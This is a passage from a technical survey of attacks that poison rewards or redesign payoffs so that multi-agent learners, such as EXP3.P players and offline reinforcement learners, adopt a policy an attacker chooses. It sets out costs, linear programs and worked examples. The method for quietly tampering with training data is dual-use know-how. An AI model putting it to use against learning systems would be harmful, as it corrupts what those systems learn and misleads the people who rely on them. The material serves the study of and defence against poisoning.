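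The designer now pays in successful rounds too, in proportion to the weight. The weights add up to about $T^{\alpha+\epsilon}/(\alpha+\epsilon)$ over T rounds, so for a fixed price η the total cost is

$$O\left(n^{1+1/p}\,T^{1-\epsilon}+n^{1/p}\,T^{\alpha+\epsilon}\right)$$

The first term covers the missed rounds and the second covers the successful ones. A larger ε reduces the first and increases the second. Both grow as $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$ when ε = (1 − α)/2. Against EXP3.P, the best choice is ε = 1/4, and both misses and costs grow as $T^{3/4}$. This is still slower than T, but over 10 million rounds it is 56 times as large as √T.

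It is unclear whether a designer could do better. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) studies the same problem with a single learner and gets the same two rates. It also proves that if an attack works on every learner with regret $O(T^{\alpha})$, the attack cost must sometimes be at least a constant times $T^{\alpha}$. The interior rate is therefore the best possible in this setting, but the gap between $\sqrt{T}$ and $T^{3/4}$ for extreme targets remains open.

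### Reporting only wins and losses

A loss of 0.75 means nothing in rock-paper-scissors, and a player who saw one would know that somebody had tampered with the game. In the discrete design, the designer replaces each fractional loss with a random draw between the two extremes. It reports U with probability

$$\frac{\ell^t_i(a)-L}{U-L}$$

and L otherwise, so the average is still $\ell^t_i(a)$. In round 1,000, a player who plays Rock against Paper has a loss of 0.75 under the boundary design. Under the discrete design, that player hears that it lost with probability 0.87 and that it won with probability 0.13. The designer never reports a tie, even though ties are natural in this game.

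The game is usually no longer zero-sum, because the designer can tell both players that they won or that they lost. In Ma and colleagues' sample table for the first round, both players lose when both play Rock. Players who compared results would notice this immediately, so the disguise works only if each player sees only its own result. Ma and colleagues support this design with simulations rather than a separate theorem.

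The random draws let the designer avoid a restriction on fixed payoff tables. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Game Changer Problem*, study which targets a designer can install with a fixed table whose entries come from a short list of values. In a two-player zero-sum game, the list needs at least three values, because the first player's payoff at the target must be higher than when the first player deviates and lower than when the second player does. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly three values, so the target must have the middle one, a tie. If the designer's cost counted only the entries in play, declaring Rock against Paper a tie would cost 2 in every round where the players chose that target. If the game need not be zero-sum, two values are enough to make any target strictly dominant, but the target must then give every player the higher value.

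Han and colleagues assume rational players who seek an equilibrium of the new payoff table. They count each changed entry only once, so they have no recurring penalty to avoid. For a zero-sum game, they find exactly the table that requires the smallest total change. They try each allowed value at the target entry, and each time they give every other entry the allowed value closest to its original that keeps the target a strict equilibrium.

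### Simulations

Ma and colleagues ran all these designs against EXP3.P players for between 10,000 and 10 million rounds, and averaged the results over five trials. They measured cost with p = 1. The table gives the share of rounds in which the players chose the target, followed by the designer's average cost per round:

| Game | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds | 1 million rounds | 10 million rounds |
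|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | 60%, 0.98 | 82%, 0.44 | 94%, 0.15 | 98%, 0.05 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 41%, 9.4 | 77%, 4.2 | 92%, 1.4 | 98%, 0.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85%, 0.71 | 94%, 0.28 | 98%, 0.09 | 99%, 0.03 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, boundary design | 34%, 1.7 | 60%, 1.2 | 76%, 0.73 | 88%, 0.40 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, discrete design | 35%, 1.7 | 59%, 1.2 | 75%, 0.79 | 88%, 0.41 |

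The designer's cost per round falls in every game, but the total cost keeps rising. In the volunteer's dilemma, the total grows from about 9,800 over 10,000 rounds to about 500,000 over 10 million. Each missed round costs about 2.4 on average, close to the 7/3 that the designer pays when a single player refuses to volunteer, so probably only one of the three players refuses in most missed rounds.

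In simulation, the players learn faster than the theory guarantees. For the prisoners, the EXP3.P bound allows about 124√T missed rounds, meaning rounds in which they are not both silent. This exceeds T itself until T reaches about 15,000, yet the simulated prisoners were both silent in 85 per cent of the first 10,000 rounds. Over 10 million rounds, the bound allows misses in 3.9 per cent of rounds, and they missed about 1 per cent.

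In the commons game, two farmers share a pasture and each decides how many sheep to graze, up to 15. A sheep sells for √(30 − s), where s is the total number of sheep. In equilibrium, each farmer grazes 12 and they earn about 59 in total. The designer wants them to graze 10 each, which would earn them about 63 in total. It taxes a farmer who grazes more than 10 while the other grazes 10 or fewer, and subsidises a farmer who grazes exactly 10 unless the other does too. With 16 actions instead of two, the farmers take longer to learn. In the shortest runs, the changes to their payoffs average 9.4 per round, about twice what the farmers would gain from moving to the target. After 10 million rounds, the average falls to 0.5.

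Rock-paper-scissors is the slowest, as expected from the $T^{3/4}$ rate. These figures are for ε = 0.3. At 10 million rounds, successful rounds account for at most 0.1 of the boundary design's cost of 0.40 per round, and misses account for the rest. In theory, the cost is lowest at ε = 0.25, but in the simulations it was lowest between 0.3 and 0.4. Ma and colleagues attribute this difference to the runs being too short, and when they extended the runs to 100 million rounds, the ε with the lowest cost was closer to 0.25.

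### Other players and less informed designers

The simulated games have at most three players, so they do not test how cost grows with n. They also have only one state, unlike Markov games. Every player uses EXP3.P, and the theorems require every player to have low regret. If one prisoner always confessed, the other would still learn to stay silent, because silence is dominant in the redesigned game. The designer would incur a cost of 5 in almost every round without reaching the target.

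Ma and Zhou attacked ExpRb, a variant of Exp3 designed to keep its regret low as long as the total corruption stays within a budget set in advance. The learner had two actions, with constant losses of 1 and 0, and the attack tried to make it choose the one with loss 1. Over a million rounds (T = 10⁶), plain Exp3 chose that action 92 per cent of the time under attack. ExpRb chose it 90 per cent of the time with a budget of √T, about the largest that still lets it match Exp3's normal regret. With a budget of $T^{0.9}$, ExpRb still chose it 51 per cent of the time, and the attacker had to change the losses by nearly five times as much per round as against Exp3.

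Low regret is a weak defence against this kind of attack. Ma and Zhou give an example in which one action always loses 1 and the other loses 1 − 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. A learner that picks the worse action in every round has a total regret of √T, which is within the normal guarantee, so an attacker who promotes that action can succeed completely without breaking the guarantee. Ma and Zhou leave open how to defend against attackers who promote a particular action, and Ma and colleagues leave defences against malicious redesign to future work.

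Designers may not need to know the game as fully as Ma and colleagues assume. Without thresholding, the interior formula uses only the n losses at the target and the number of players who complied. Ma and Zhou's attacker knows none of the losses in advance. It sees each loss as it occurs, reports the maximum loss whenever the learner picks an action other than the target, and reduces the target's loss only when it is too close to the maximum. This works for one learner because the attacker only needs the target to look better than the worst possible result. The attacker does need to know how fast the learner's regret grows, or an upper bound on that rate, to set how quickly its reductions shrink. For several players, *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows that a designer who doesn't know their payoffs at the start can infer the relative values from how they react to payments.

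## Poisoning a dataset to make a target dominant, and how cost grows with the number of players

An attacker on offline learners must change the dataset before the players read it and cannot react to anything they do afterwards. Wu and colleagues show that such an attacker can still install any deterministic policy if the dataset is large enough, and they work out the cost of doing so.

The attacker might bribe the people who played the recorded games to report false rewards, or break into the computer that stores the data. The attacker can change every player's reward in every record, as long as the new values stay within [−b, b], but cannot change the states or actions or add records. The design cost is the sum of the absolute values of all the changes, so a record in which one player's reward rises by 1 and another's falls by 2 adds 3.

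The attacker does not know which algorithm the learners use. It assumes only that they will play a policy that is dominant by a margin ι in every state and period, if one exists. Making the target a Nash equilibrium would require smaller changes to the rewards, but the attacker would then need to know which equilibrium the learners choose when there are several.

### Why the attacker must look at joint actions

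The game from Wu and colleagues in which the first action always earns one more than the second shows how an attack on each player separately wastes effort. Suppose the dataset has 20 records, distributed as follows, with the first player's reward listed first:

| | Second plays action 1 | Second plays action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First plays action 1 | 3, 3 (1 record) | 1, 2 (9 records) |
| First plays action 2 | 2, 1 (9 records) | 0, 0 (1 record) |

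The attacker wants both players to choose action 1, with a margin of 0.5. The joint data already meets this goal. But if the attacker averages each player's rewards while ignoring the other player's action, action 1 averages 1.2 and action 2 averages 1.8. The attacker would then raise the average for action 1 by 1.1 over ten records for each player, at a total cost of 22.

Separate attacks can also do too little. For example, a dataset might hold 20 records of the original prisoner's dilemma, in which both prisoners stayed silent nine times, both confessed nine times, and each confessed alone once. Silence led to an average of 2.3 years in prison and confession to 3.7. An attacker who wants the prisoners to stay silent and looks only at these averages would not change the data. Learners who compare joint actions would see that confessing takes a year off a prisoner's sentence whatever the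 other does, and would confess.

### Poisoning a game with one stage

With one state and one period, the learners estimate a single payoff table. Let $r^{\circ}$ be the original recorded rewards, $r^{\dagger}$ the poisoned ones, and N(a) the number of records of the joint action a. If the learners simply average the rewards they see, the attacker solves

$$\min_{r^{\dagger}}\;\lVert r^{\circ}-r^{\dagger}\rVert_1$$

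subject to

$$R^{\dagger}_i(a)=\frac{1}{N(a)}\sum_{k:\,a^{(k)}=a} r^{\dagger,(k)}_i,\qquad R^{\dagger}_i(\pi^{\dagger}_i,a_{-i})\ge R^{\dagger}_i(a_i,a_{-i})+\iota,\qquad r^{\dagger,(k)}_i\in[-b,b]$$

The first condition reproduces the learners' averages. The second makes the target action better than each alternative by the margin ι, for every player and every combination of the others' actions. The attacker can always meet these conditions if ι is at most 2b, because it can set a player's reward to b whenever that player chose the target action and to −b otherwise.

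Han and colleagues point out that making a target dominant splits into separate problems, one for each player and each combination of the others' actions. Each problem involves only that player's rewards for different actions while the others' actions stay fixed. The attacker can raise the reward for the target action or lower the rewards for the better alternatives. If every joint action has the same number of records, raising the target's reward never has a higher cost, because one increase can lift it above all the alternatives. When the counts differ, lowering the reward for an alternative with few records may have a lower cost.

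In the original prisoner's dilemma, confessing saves each prisoner a year whether the other confesses or stays silent, so the attack has four comparisons to reverse. If the dataset has 100 records of each joint action and silence must be better by half a year, each comparison costs 1.5 × 100 = 150 to reverse, and the whole attack costs 600. Half of this goes on comparisons in which the other prisoner confesses, which will not happen once the attack has worked. A designer who promises payments would pay nothing for these cases, but the offline attacker has to change the records for them.

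### Learners who allow for error

Careful learners treat every reward within ρ of the average as possible, so ρ is the half-width of their confidence interval. The attacker must make the target action better than every alternative by ι even if the target's true reward is at the bottom of its interval and the alternative's is at the top. This raises the required difference between their averages from ι to ι + 2ρ.

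One common choice of half-width is

$$\rho=2b\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(H|\mathcal S|A^n/\delta\right)}{N}}$$

where |S| is the number of states and δ is the chance of error the learners accept. For the prisoners, with b = 5, δ = 0.05 and 100 records of each joint action, ρ is about 2.1 years. The cost of the attack rises from 600 to about 2,270. With 10,000 records of each joint action, ρ falls to 0.21. The attack then costs about 77,000 instead of 60,000, so the learners' caution adds only 28 per cent.

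The learners' caution raises the cost of the attack but does not prevent it. Wu and colleagues consider a family of algorithms that compute Q values and then adjust them for uncertainty. Pessimistic versions lower the values of actions with few records, and optimistic versions raise them. As long as the adjustment is no larger than the confidence intervals allow, the learner arrives at a Nash equilibrium of some game consistent with the data. The attacker has made the target the only equilibrium of every such game, so all these learners adopt it.

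### Several states and periods

In a Markov game, the learners are also uncertain about which state follows each joint action. They consider every transition distribution whose total absolute difference from the recorded frequencies is at most $\rho^P$. The reward intervals and these distributions together define a confidence set of games, and the attacker must make the target dominant in all of them.

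Wu and colleagues do this by working backwards from the last period with two Q values for each joint action. The lower one, $\underline Q$, is what a player can expect in the worst plausible game, and the upper one, $\overline Q$, is what it can expect in the best. In the last period they are the ends of the reward interval. Before that,

$$\underline Q_{i,h}(s,a)=\min_{R}R_{i,h}(s,a)+\min_{P}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\underline Q_{i,h+1}\big(s',\pi^{\dagger}_{h+1}(s')\big)$$

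$$\overline Q_{i,h}(s,a)=\max_{R}R_{i,h}(s,a)+\max_{P}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\overline Q_{i,h+1}\big(s',\pi^{\dagger}_{h+1}(s')\big)$$

where R and P range over the rewards and transitions that the learners find plausible. The attacker then requires

$$\underline Q_{i,h}\big(s,(\pi^{\dagger}_{i,h}(s),a_{-i})\big)\;\ge\;\overline Q_{i,h}\big(s,(a_i,a_{-i})\big)+\iota$$

for every player, period, state, alternative action and combination of the others' actions.

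In the two-day version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner gets 3 more years on the second day in the harsh state than in the ordinary one. If every record shows joint silence leading to the ordinary state but $\rho^P$ is 0.2, the learners still allow for up to a 10 per cent chance of the harsh state, because moving 0.1 from one state to the other changes two probabilities by 0.1 each, a total of 0.2. This reduces the lower Q value for joint silence on the first day by 0.3 years. The errors add up over the periods, so the attacker needs a larger difference between average rewards in a long game than in a short one.

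### When the attack is possible

Wu and colleagues prove that the attacker can always succeed if

$$\iota\;\le\;2b-(H+1)\rho$$

for the half-width of every reward interval. To see why, consider the attack that sets a player's reward to b whenever it chose the target action and to −b otherwise. Each period of following the target is then worth at least b − ρ to the player. With H periods, the lower Q value for the target action in the first period is at least H(b − ρ). A player who deviates in the first period gets at most −b + ρ immediately. It gets at most b in each later period, because the learners know that no reward exceeds b. The difference between following and deviating is therefore at least

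$$H(b-\rho)-\big[-b+\rho+(H-1)b\big]=2b-(H+1)\rho$$

The transition uncertainty has no effect here because this attack makes every state equally good for players who follow the target. The learners' knowledge of b helps the attacker. If they thought later rewards could be as high as b + ρ, the same attack would need ι to be at most 2b − 2Hρ.

The condition requires a minimum number of records. In the two-day example, b is 8, because the longest sentence is 8 years in the harsh state. With a margin of half a year and δ = 0.05, 56 records of each joint action in each state and period are enough, or 224 records per state and period across the four joint actions. With ten players and everything else unchanged, the attacker needs 109 records of each joint action to be sure of success. There are then 1,024 joint actions, so the total is more than 111,000 records per state and period.

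Wu and colleagues require full coverage, meaning that every joint action appears at least once in every state and period. If a joint action is missing, the learners fill the gap with a default value that the attacker cannot edit. If that default is b for an alternative to the target action, the attacker cannot make the target action better than the alternative. Even if the learners fill gaps at random, the attacker cannot guarantee that the target will be dominant.

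### Why this is a linear program

A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums, and standard software solves large ones efficiently. Most of the attacker's problem has this form, since averages are weighted sums. The design cost contains absolute values, but the attacker can replace each one with a new unknown t that must be at least as large as the change in either direction. Minimizing the sum of these unknowns then gives the same total as minimizing the sum of the absolute values.

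The transition sets are harder to deal with. The upper Q value multiplies the probabilities P by the next period's Q values, and both are unknown while the attacker is choosing rewards. Wu and colleagues solve this with linear programming duality, which turns a maximization into a minimization with the same answer. They let each probability vary by up to $\rho^P$ on its own, and the largest expected future value then equals

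$$\min_{u,v\ge 0,\;w}\;\sum_{s'}\Big[\hat P(s')(u_{s'}-v_{s'})+\rho^P(u_{s'}+v_{s'})\Big]+w$$

subject to $u_{s'}-v_{s'}+w\ge\overline Q_{i,h+1}(s',\pi^{\dagger}_{h+1}(s'))$ for every next state. The new unknowns u, v and w multiply only $\hat P$ and $\rho^P$, which the attacker can read off the data. Any values that meet the conditions give a safe upper bound, so the attacker can choose them together with the rewards in one large linear program. The lower Q values work the same way. Letting each probability vary on its own admits more transitions than the original confidence set, so the attack remains valid but may cost more than necessary.

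This program grows with the number of players, n. For a single stage, it has one unknown for each recorded reward and n(A − 1)Aⁿ⁻¹ margin conditions. (Wu and colleagues omit the factor n from this count, although every player has its own comparisons.) Han and colleagues note that their own method for redesigning payoff tables cannot avoid a running time exponential in n, because the table itself has nAⁿ entries.

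### From a whole game to single periods

Let C* be the cost of the cheapest attack. Each recorded reward can change by at most 2b, so if no joint action has more than $\overline N$ records in any state and period,

$$0\;\le\;C^*\;\le\;2b\,\overline N H|\mathcal S|\,nA^n$$

The lower limit applies when the target is already dominant by the margin in every plausible game. For anything in between, Wu and colleagues compare C* with the costs $C^*_h$ of poisoning each period as if it were a separate game:

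$$C^*_H\;\le\;C^*\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}C^*_h\;+\;n\overline N H|\mathcal S|\left(2b+H\overline\rho A^n\right)$$

Here $\overline\rho$ is the largest half-width of any reward interval. In the last product, the 2b term would cover changing every player's reward at the target profile by 2b in each state and period. The $\overline\rho$ term allows for uncertainty that builds up over the periods.

The two-day example shows why poisoning a whole game can cost either less or more than poisoning each of its tables separately. Assume that the learners trust their averages, that there are N records of each joint action in the first day's table and in both second-day tables, and that the margin is half a year. If an attacker who wants silence on both days poisoned the three tables separately, each would cost 6N, for a total of 18N. But a prisoner who confesses on the first day while the partner stays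 silent also brings about the harsh state, which adds 3 years on the second day. Silence is therefore already better by 2 years when the partner is silent. The attacker needs to change the first day's rewards only for the case in which the partner confesses, which lowers the total cost to 15N.

Suppose the attacker instead wants confession on both days. Confession is already better by a year in each table taken separately, so poisoning the tables one at a time would cost nothing. Over both days, however, a prisoner whose partner is silent on the first day expects 8 years from confessing and 6 from silence. The attacker has to make up 2.5 years for each prisoner, at a total cost of 5N.

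The general lower bound contains only $C^*_H$ because the last period is the only one with no future that could help the attacker. The bound becomes stronger if the learners know little about transitions. If they find it plausible that every joint action leads to every state with equal probability, the target must also be dominant in a game where actions have no effect on the future. The attacker must then make the target dominant in each period separately, so the total cost is at least the sum of the $C^*_h$. In the two-day example, the cost of installing silence with such learners is at least 18N instead of 15N.

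### Dominance gaps

Within one period, the cost comes down to the dominance gaps. For player i, state s and given actions $a_{-i}$ by the others, the gap is

$$d_{i,h}(s,a_{-i})=\Big[\max_{a_i\neq\pi^{\dagger}_{i,h}(s)}\big(\hat R_{i,h}(s,a_i,a_{-i})+\rho\big)-\big(\hat R_{i,h}(s,\pi^{\dagger}_{i,h}(s),a_{-i})-\rho\big)+\iota\Big]_+$$

where $\hat R$ is the average reward before the attack, each ρ belongs to the entry beside it, and the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The gap is how far the attacker must raise the reward for the target action to make it win by the margin. If Δ is the sum of all the gaps in a period and every target reward can rise this far without exceeding b, then

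$$\underline N\,\Delta\;\le\;C^*_h\;\le\;\overline N\,\Delta$$

where $\underline N$ and $\overline N$ are the smallest and largest numbers of records of any joint action in that period.

The number of gaps is nAⁿ⁻¹ per state, but many of them may be zero. In the volunteer's dilemma, an attacker who wants everybody to volunteer has no gap to close when all the others refuse, because refusing then costs a player 10. In every other case refusing gains 1, so the gap is 1 + ι if the learners trust their averages. With N records of each joint action, the total cost is

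$$N\,n\left(2^{n-1}-1\right)(1+\iota)$$

With a margin of 0.5, this comes to 13.5N for three players and 7,665N for ten. Exponential growth can therefore arise in ordinary games. In the repeated games of Ma and colleagues, where only changes to the entries actually played count toward the cost, the bound on the cost grew only as n².

### The most expensive game

Wu and colleagues construct a game in which the attacker has to reverse every player's preference. Each player receives −b for the target action and b for any other action, whatever the other players do. The dataset has N records of each joint action, and all the reward intervals have the same half-width ρ.

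The attacker raises the reward for the target action from −b to b. That is still not enough, because the alternatives also earn b, so the attacker lowers them to b − 2ρ − ι. With two actions per player, this costs 2b + 2ρ + ι for each player and each combination of the others' actions, multiplied by N. To extend the example to a Markov game, Wu and colleagues repeat this table in every state and period and make all transitions equally likely, so that no action affects the future. The cost is then

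$$C^*\;\ge\;N H|\mathcal S|\,nA^{n-1}(2b+2\rho+\iota)$$

With two actions, the attack reaches this bound exactly. With more, the attacker has to lower A − 1 alternatives each time, and 2b + (A − 1)(2ρ + ι) takes the place of the last factor. (Wu and colleagues add a correction to the dominance gaps for rewards that would otherwise exceed b, but it counts one of these reductions twice. For two actions it would give 2b + 4ρ + 2ι, more than their own attack costs.)

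The table shows the cost for a single stage with two actions, b = 1, ρ = 0.1 and ι = 0.1. There are 4,000 records of each joint action, enough for intervals this narrow even with ten players if δ = 0.05.

| Players | Joint actions | Recorded rewards | Cost of the attack | Average change per recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 32,000 | 36,800 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 32 | 640,000 | 736,000 | 1.15 |
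| 10 | 1,024 | 40,960,000 | 47,104,000 | 1.15 |

The cost is 1,280 times as high with ten players as with two, but so is the number of recorded rewards. Wu and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from dividing their bound by the NnAⁿ rewards that a fully covered dataset contains. For one stage, the bound on the average change per recorded reward is

$$\frac{N\,nA^{n-1}(2b+2\rho+\iota)}{N\,nA^{n}}=\frac{2b+2\rho+\iota}{A}$$

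This does not depend on n, so each record does not become harder to poison as players join. The cost grows exponentially because the dataset must cover every joint action and, in this game, the attacker must tamper with all of them.

The bound's growth also depends on what stays fixed as n increases. If the total number of records is fixed at K and spread evenly over the joint actions, then N = K/Aⁿ and the bound becomes Kn(2b + 2ρ + ι)/A. For a given ρ, this grows only in proportion to the number of players, because each record contains one reward per player. However, the number of records needed to cover every joint action grows exponentially. With ten players and two actions each, covering every joint action once takes at least 1,024 records.

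The result also depends on measuring cost as the sum of the changes. If the cost were the largest change to any single reward, the attacker could raise the target action's reward and lower the alternatives' rewards by b + ρ + ι/2 each, which is 1.15 here for any number of players. An attacker who pays for each bribe would care about the sum, but one who has broken into the database and fears only that a large change will be noticed might care more about the maximum.

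A high attack cost protects learners only if the attacker's budget is limited. Wu and colleagues knew of no defence designed for offline learners in multiplayer games. Researchers have since begun to work on the problem, for example in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026).

### The cheaper goal and what it gives up

Wu and colleagues describe the exponential cost as the price of assuming so little about the learners. Dominance takes n(A − 1)Aⁿ⁻¹ comparisons per stage, because each player's target action must beat every alternative against every combination of the others' actions. A strict Nash equilibrium takes only n(A − 1), because the others' actions stay fixed at the target. With two actions, the numbers are:

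| Players | Comparisons for dominance | Comparisons for strict Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 80 | 5 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 10 |

In the game with the highest attack cost, every comparison adds the same amount to that cost. With ten players and two actions each, making the target a strict Nash equilibrium instead of a dominant one would therefore cost 1/512 as much. The attacker would also need less data, because learners can check whether a profile is an equilibrium using only records of the profile itself and of deviations by a single player. These make up 11 of the 1,024 joint actions. Wu and colleagues accept this weaker coverage only if the attacker can rely on the learners to agree on a unique Nash equilibrium.

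In a general-sum game, where one player's gain need not be another's loss, that is a risky assumption. Here is the most expensive game for two players after an attacker has made the target profile a strict Nash equilibrium and changed nothing else, again with b = 1, ρ = 0.1 and ι = 0.1:

| | Second plays target | Second plays other action |
|---|---|---|
| First plays target | 1, 1 | −1, 0.7 |
| First plays other action | 0.7, −1 | 1, 1 |

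The attack now costs 4.6N instead of 9.2N. However, the profile in which both players choose the other action is also a strict Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs, and it is safer. A player who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either action expects 0 from the target action and 0.85 from the alternative. Learners who reason this way would not play the attacker's equilibrium.

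The volunteer's dilemma has the same problem with three or more players. If the attacker changes only the rewards for refusing when everybody else volunteers, universal volunteering becomes an equilibrium. But the old equilibria, in which one player volunteers and the rest free-ride, remain because the attacker has not changed the rewards that support them.

Dominance is not the only way to rule out other equilibria. Han and colleagues give a small game with a unique Nash equilibrium that is not a strict dominant strategy equilibrium:

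| | Second plays action 1 | Second plays action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First plays action 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First plays action 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |

Action 1 is dominant for the second player. The first player is indifferent if the second plays action 2, but since the second never will, the first also plays action 1.

An attacker could extend this idea to n players by putting them in order. The attacker makes the target action dominant for the first player, then makes each later player's target action best whenever all the earlier players choose theirs. With A actions per player, this takes Aⁿ − 1 comparisons. For ten players with two actions each, that is 1,023 instead of 5,120, but the number still grows exponentially with n. The attacker must also assume that each player after the first expects the earlier ones to avoid dominated actions.

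Han and colleagues install dominant strategies in general-sum games partly because it is difficult to check whether such a game has only one Nash equilibrium. This check is not difficult in two-player zero-sum games, so an attacker there can instead make the target the only Nash equilibrium, which requires smaller changes to the rewards than making it dominant.

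## Poisoning a zero-sum dataset to create a false Nash equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, an attacker can make the target the only Nash equilibrium by making it strict. Wu, Zhu and colleagues use this fact to build a poisoning attack in *On Faking a Nash Equilibrium* (2023), later published as *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibria for Markov Games* (2024).

Each record holds a state, a joint action and a single reward r for the first player, and the second player receives −r. The design cost and the limits on the changes are the same as in the dominance attack, except that the cost counts only the first player's rewards.

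All the tables below show the first player's reward, which the first player wants to be high and the second wants to be low. (The inequalities in the main text of the paper assume the opposite, but its Q function and proofs follow this convention.)

### Why a strict equilibrium is the only one

Let v be the first player's reward at the target profile $\pi^{\dagger}=(\pi^{\dagger}_1,\pi^{\dagger}_2)$. The target is a strict Nash equilibrium if

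$$R(a_1,\pi^{\dagger}_2)\;<\;v\;<\;R(\pi^{\dagger}_1,a_2)$$

for all alternatives $a_1$ and $a_2$. In the table, v must be the largest entry in its column and the smallest in its row, with no ties.

Let (x, y) be any equilibrium, in which either player may randomize. The first player can't gain by switching from x to the target action, so R(x, y) is at least $R(\pi^{\dagger}_1,y)$. That value is an average of entries in the target's row, so it is at least v, and more than v if y gives any probability to another action. By the same reasoning for the second player, R(x, y) is at most $R(x,\pi^{\dagger}_2)$, which is at most v, and less than v if x gives any probability to another action. Both bounds can hold only if R(x, y) equals v and both players always play their target actions, so the target is the only equilibrium.

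This argument depends on using a single number to compare both players' incentives. It fails for the altered prisoner's dilemma, where mutual silence and mutual confession are both strict equilibria.

Conversely, a pure equilibrium with a tie is not the only equilibrium. Suppose the first player has an alternative that also earns v against the target action, while any deviation leaves the second player strictly worse off. If the first player plays the alternative with a small enough probability, the second player still has no reason to deviate, which gives a second equilibrium.

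If both players have tied alternatives, those alternatives form a smaller zero-sum game. Its value is the reward that the first player can guarantee and that the second can hold it to. If this value is at least v, the first player can mix a little of its best strategy for the smaller game into the target action, and the second player still can't push the reward below v. If the value is at most v, the second player can do the same. Either way, there is a second equilibrium. Wu (2024), in *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games*, proves the converse using a theorem by Goldman and Tucker.

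A strict target is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's overall action frequencies in a coarse correlated equilibrium together form a Nash equilibrium. If the pure target is the only Nash equilibrium, both players must always play their target actions.

### Extending the result to Markov games

In the last period of a Markov game, each state's stage game is its reward table. If the target policy is a strict equilibrium in all of these tables, it is the only equilibrium in each, which determines the value of every state in that period. These values determine the stage games one period earlier, where the same argument applies, and so on back to the first period. A policy that is a strict equilibrium in every stage game is therefore the only Markov perfect equilibrium.

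If the target is an equilibrium in every stage game but has a tie in one, that stage game has a second equilibrium with the same value. The players can switch to it without changing any earlier stage game, so the whole game has a second Markov perfect equilibrium.

The attacker must therefore make the target strict even in states that play never reaches. A tie in such a state would leave the state's value unchanged, so the players would make the same earlier decisions and still never reach it. An attacker who cares only about observed play therefore changes the rewards more than necessary by ruling out these ties.

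### The games the attacker wants and the games the learners may infer

Wu and colleagues describe the attack in terms of two sets of games. One is the unique Nash set, which contains every game whose only equilibrium is the target. The attacker works with a slightly smaller set that requires a margin ι in every state s and period h:

$$Q_h\big(s,(a_1,\pi^{\dagger}_{2,h}(s))\big)+\iota\;\le\;Q_h\big(s,\pi^{\dagger}_h(s)\big)\;\le\;Q_h\big(s,(\pi^{\dagger}_{1,h}(s),a_2)\big)-\iota$$

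With A actions per player, this gives 2(A − 1) conditions per stage game. They involve only the target's row and column, so the other entries in the table can take any value.

The other set contains the games that the attacker thinks the learners might infer from the poisoned data. Wu and colleagues call it the attacker's theory of mind, and it depends on the learners:

- For learners who simply average the recorded rewards, the set contains a single game.
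- For learners who make both a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate, it may contain two.
- Others use only part of the data. The set then contains a range of games around the averages for the whole dataset.

The attack is certain to work exactly when every game the learners might infer is in the unique Nash set. If even one of these games is outside the set, the learners may infer it and play a different equilibrium.

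### Turning the attack into a linear program

The set of games that learners might infer can have a complicated shape, especially if the learners are unsure about transitions. The attacker therefore encloses it in a box, in which each Q value varies independently between a lower limit $\underline Q$ and an upper limit $\overline Q$. If the whole box is in the unique Nash set, so is every game the learners might infer.

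For a single stage game, the attacker then chooses the poisoned rewards $r^{\dagger}$ to solve

$$\min_{r^{\dagger}}\sum_k\big|r^{(k)}-r^{\dagger,(k)}\big|$$

subject to

$$\underline Q(\pi^{\dagger})\ge\overline Q(a_1,\pi^{\dagger}_2)+\iota,\qquad \overline Q(\pi^{\dagger})\le\underline Q(\pi^{\dagger}_1,a_2)-\iota$$

As in the dominance attack, the first condition allows for the worst errors in the first player's comparison. The second condition allows for errors in the opposite direction, because the second player wants the reward to be low.

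For a Markov game, the attacker imposes these conditions in every state and period and solves for all the rewards together. If the learners are unsure about transitions, the attacker can use linear programming duality to keep the conditions linear, as in the dominance attack. Because the box may include games that the learners would never infer, the attacker may change the rewards more than necessary.

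### Rock-paper-scissors with five records

Suppose the attacker wants both players to choose Rock. The dataset has one record for each joint action in which at least one player chooses Rock, and the learners take each recorded reward at face value. With a margin of 0.01, the cheapest attack changes two records:

| | Second plays Rock | Second plays Paper | Second plays Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
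| First plays Rock | 0 | −1, changed to 0.01 | 1 |
| First plays Paper | 1, changed to −0.01 | no record | no record |
| First plays Scissors | −1 | no record | no record |

Paper originally beats Rock, so each player would want to switch from Rock to Paper. The attack makes Paper lose very slightly to Rock. This changes two rewards by 1.01 each, for the total of 2.02 that Wu and colleagues report. Changing the reward for Rock against Rock as well would not help, because the game is zero-sum and any change that makes Rock better for one player makes it equally worse for the other.

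The attacker can bring the total change to the rewards as close to 2 as it likes by shrinking the margin. But at exactly 2, Paper would tie with Rock and the target would no longer be the only equilibrium.

Wu and colleagues also describe a simple attack that sets the reward to 0 at the target, −b if only the first player deviates and b if only the second does. In this example b is 1, so the attack changes the reward in each Paper record by 2, for a total change of 4. The other records already have the right values.

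Some even simpler attacks fail. Raising the recorded reward for Rock against Rock to 1, the maximum, would be an obvious move against a single learner, but in a zero-sum game it gives the second player the worst possible result and so an incentive to switch actions. Relabeling all the recorded actions as Rock would leave no records of the alternatives, so the learners' choice would depend on how they treat missing data.

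### How much data the attack needs

The attack only needs records of joint actions in which at least one player chooses the target action, while the dominance attack needs records of all joint actions. With A actions per player, the first requirement covers 2A − 1 of the A² joint actions, which is 5 of 9 in rock-paper-scissors and 19 of 100 with ten actions each.

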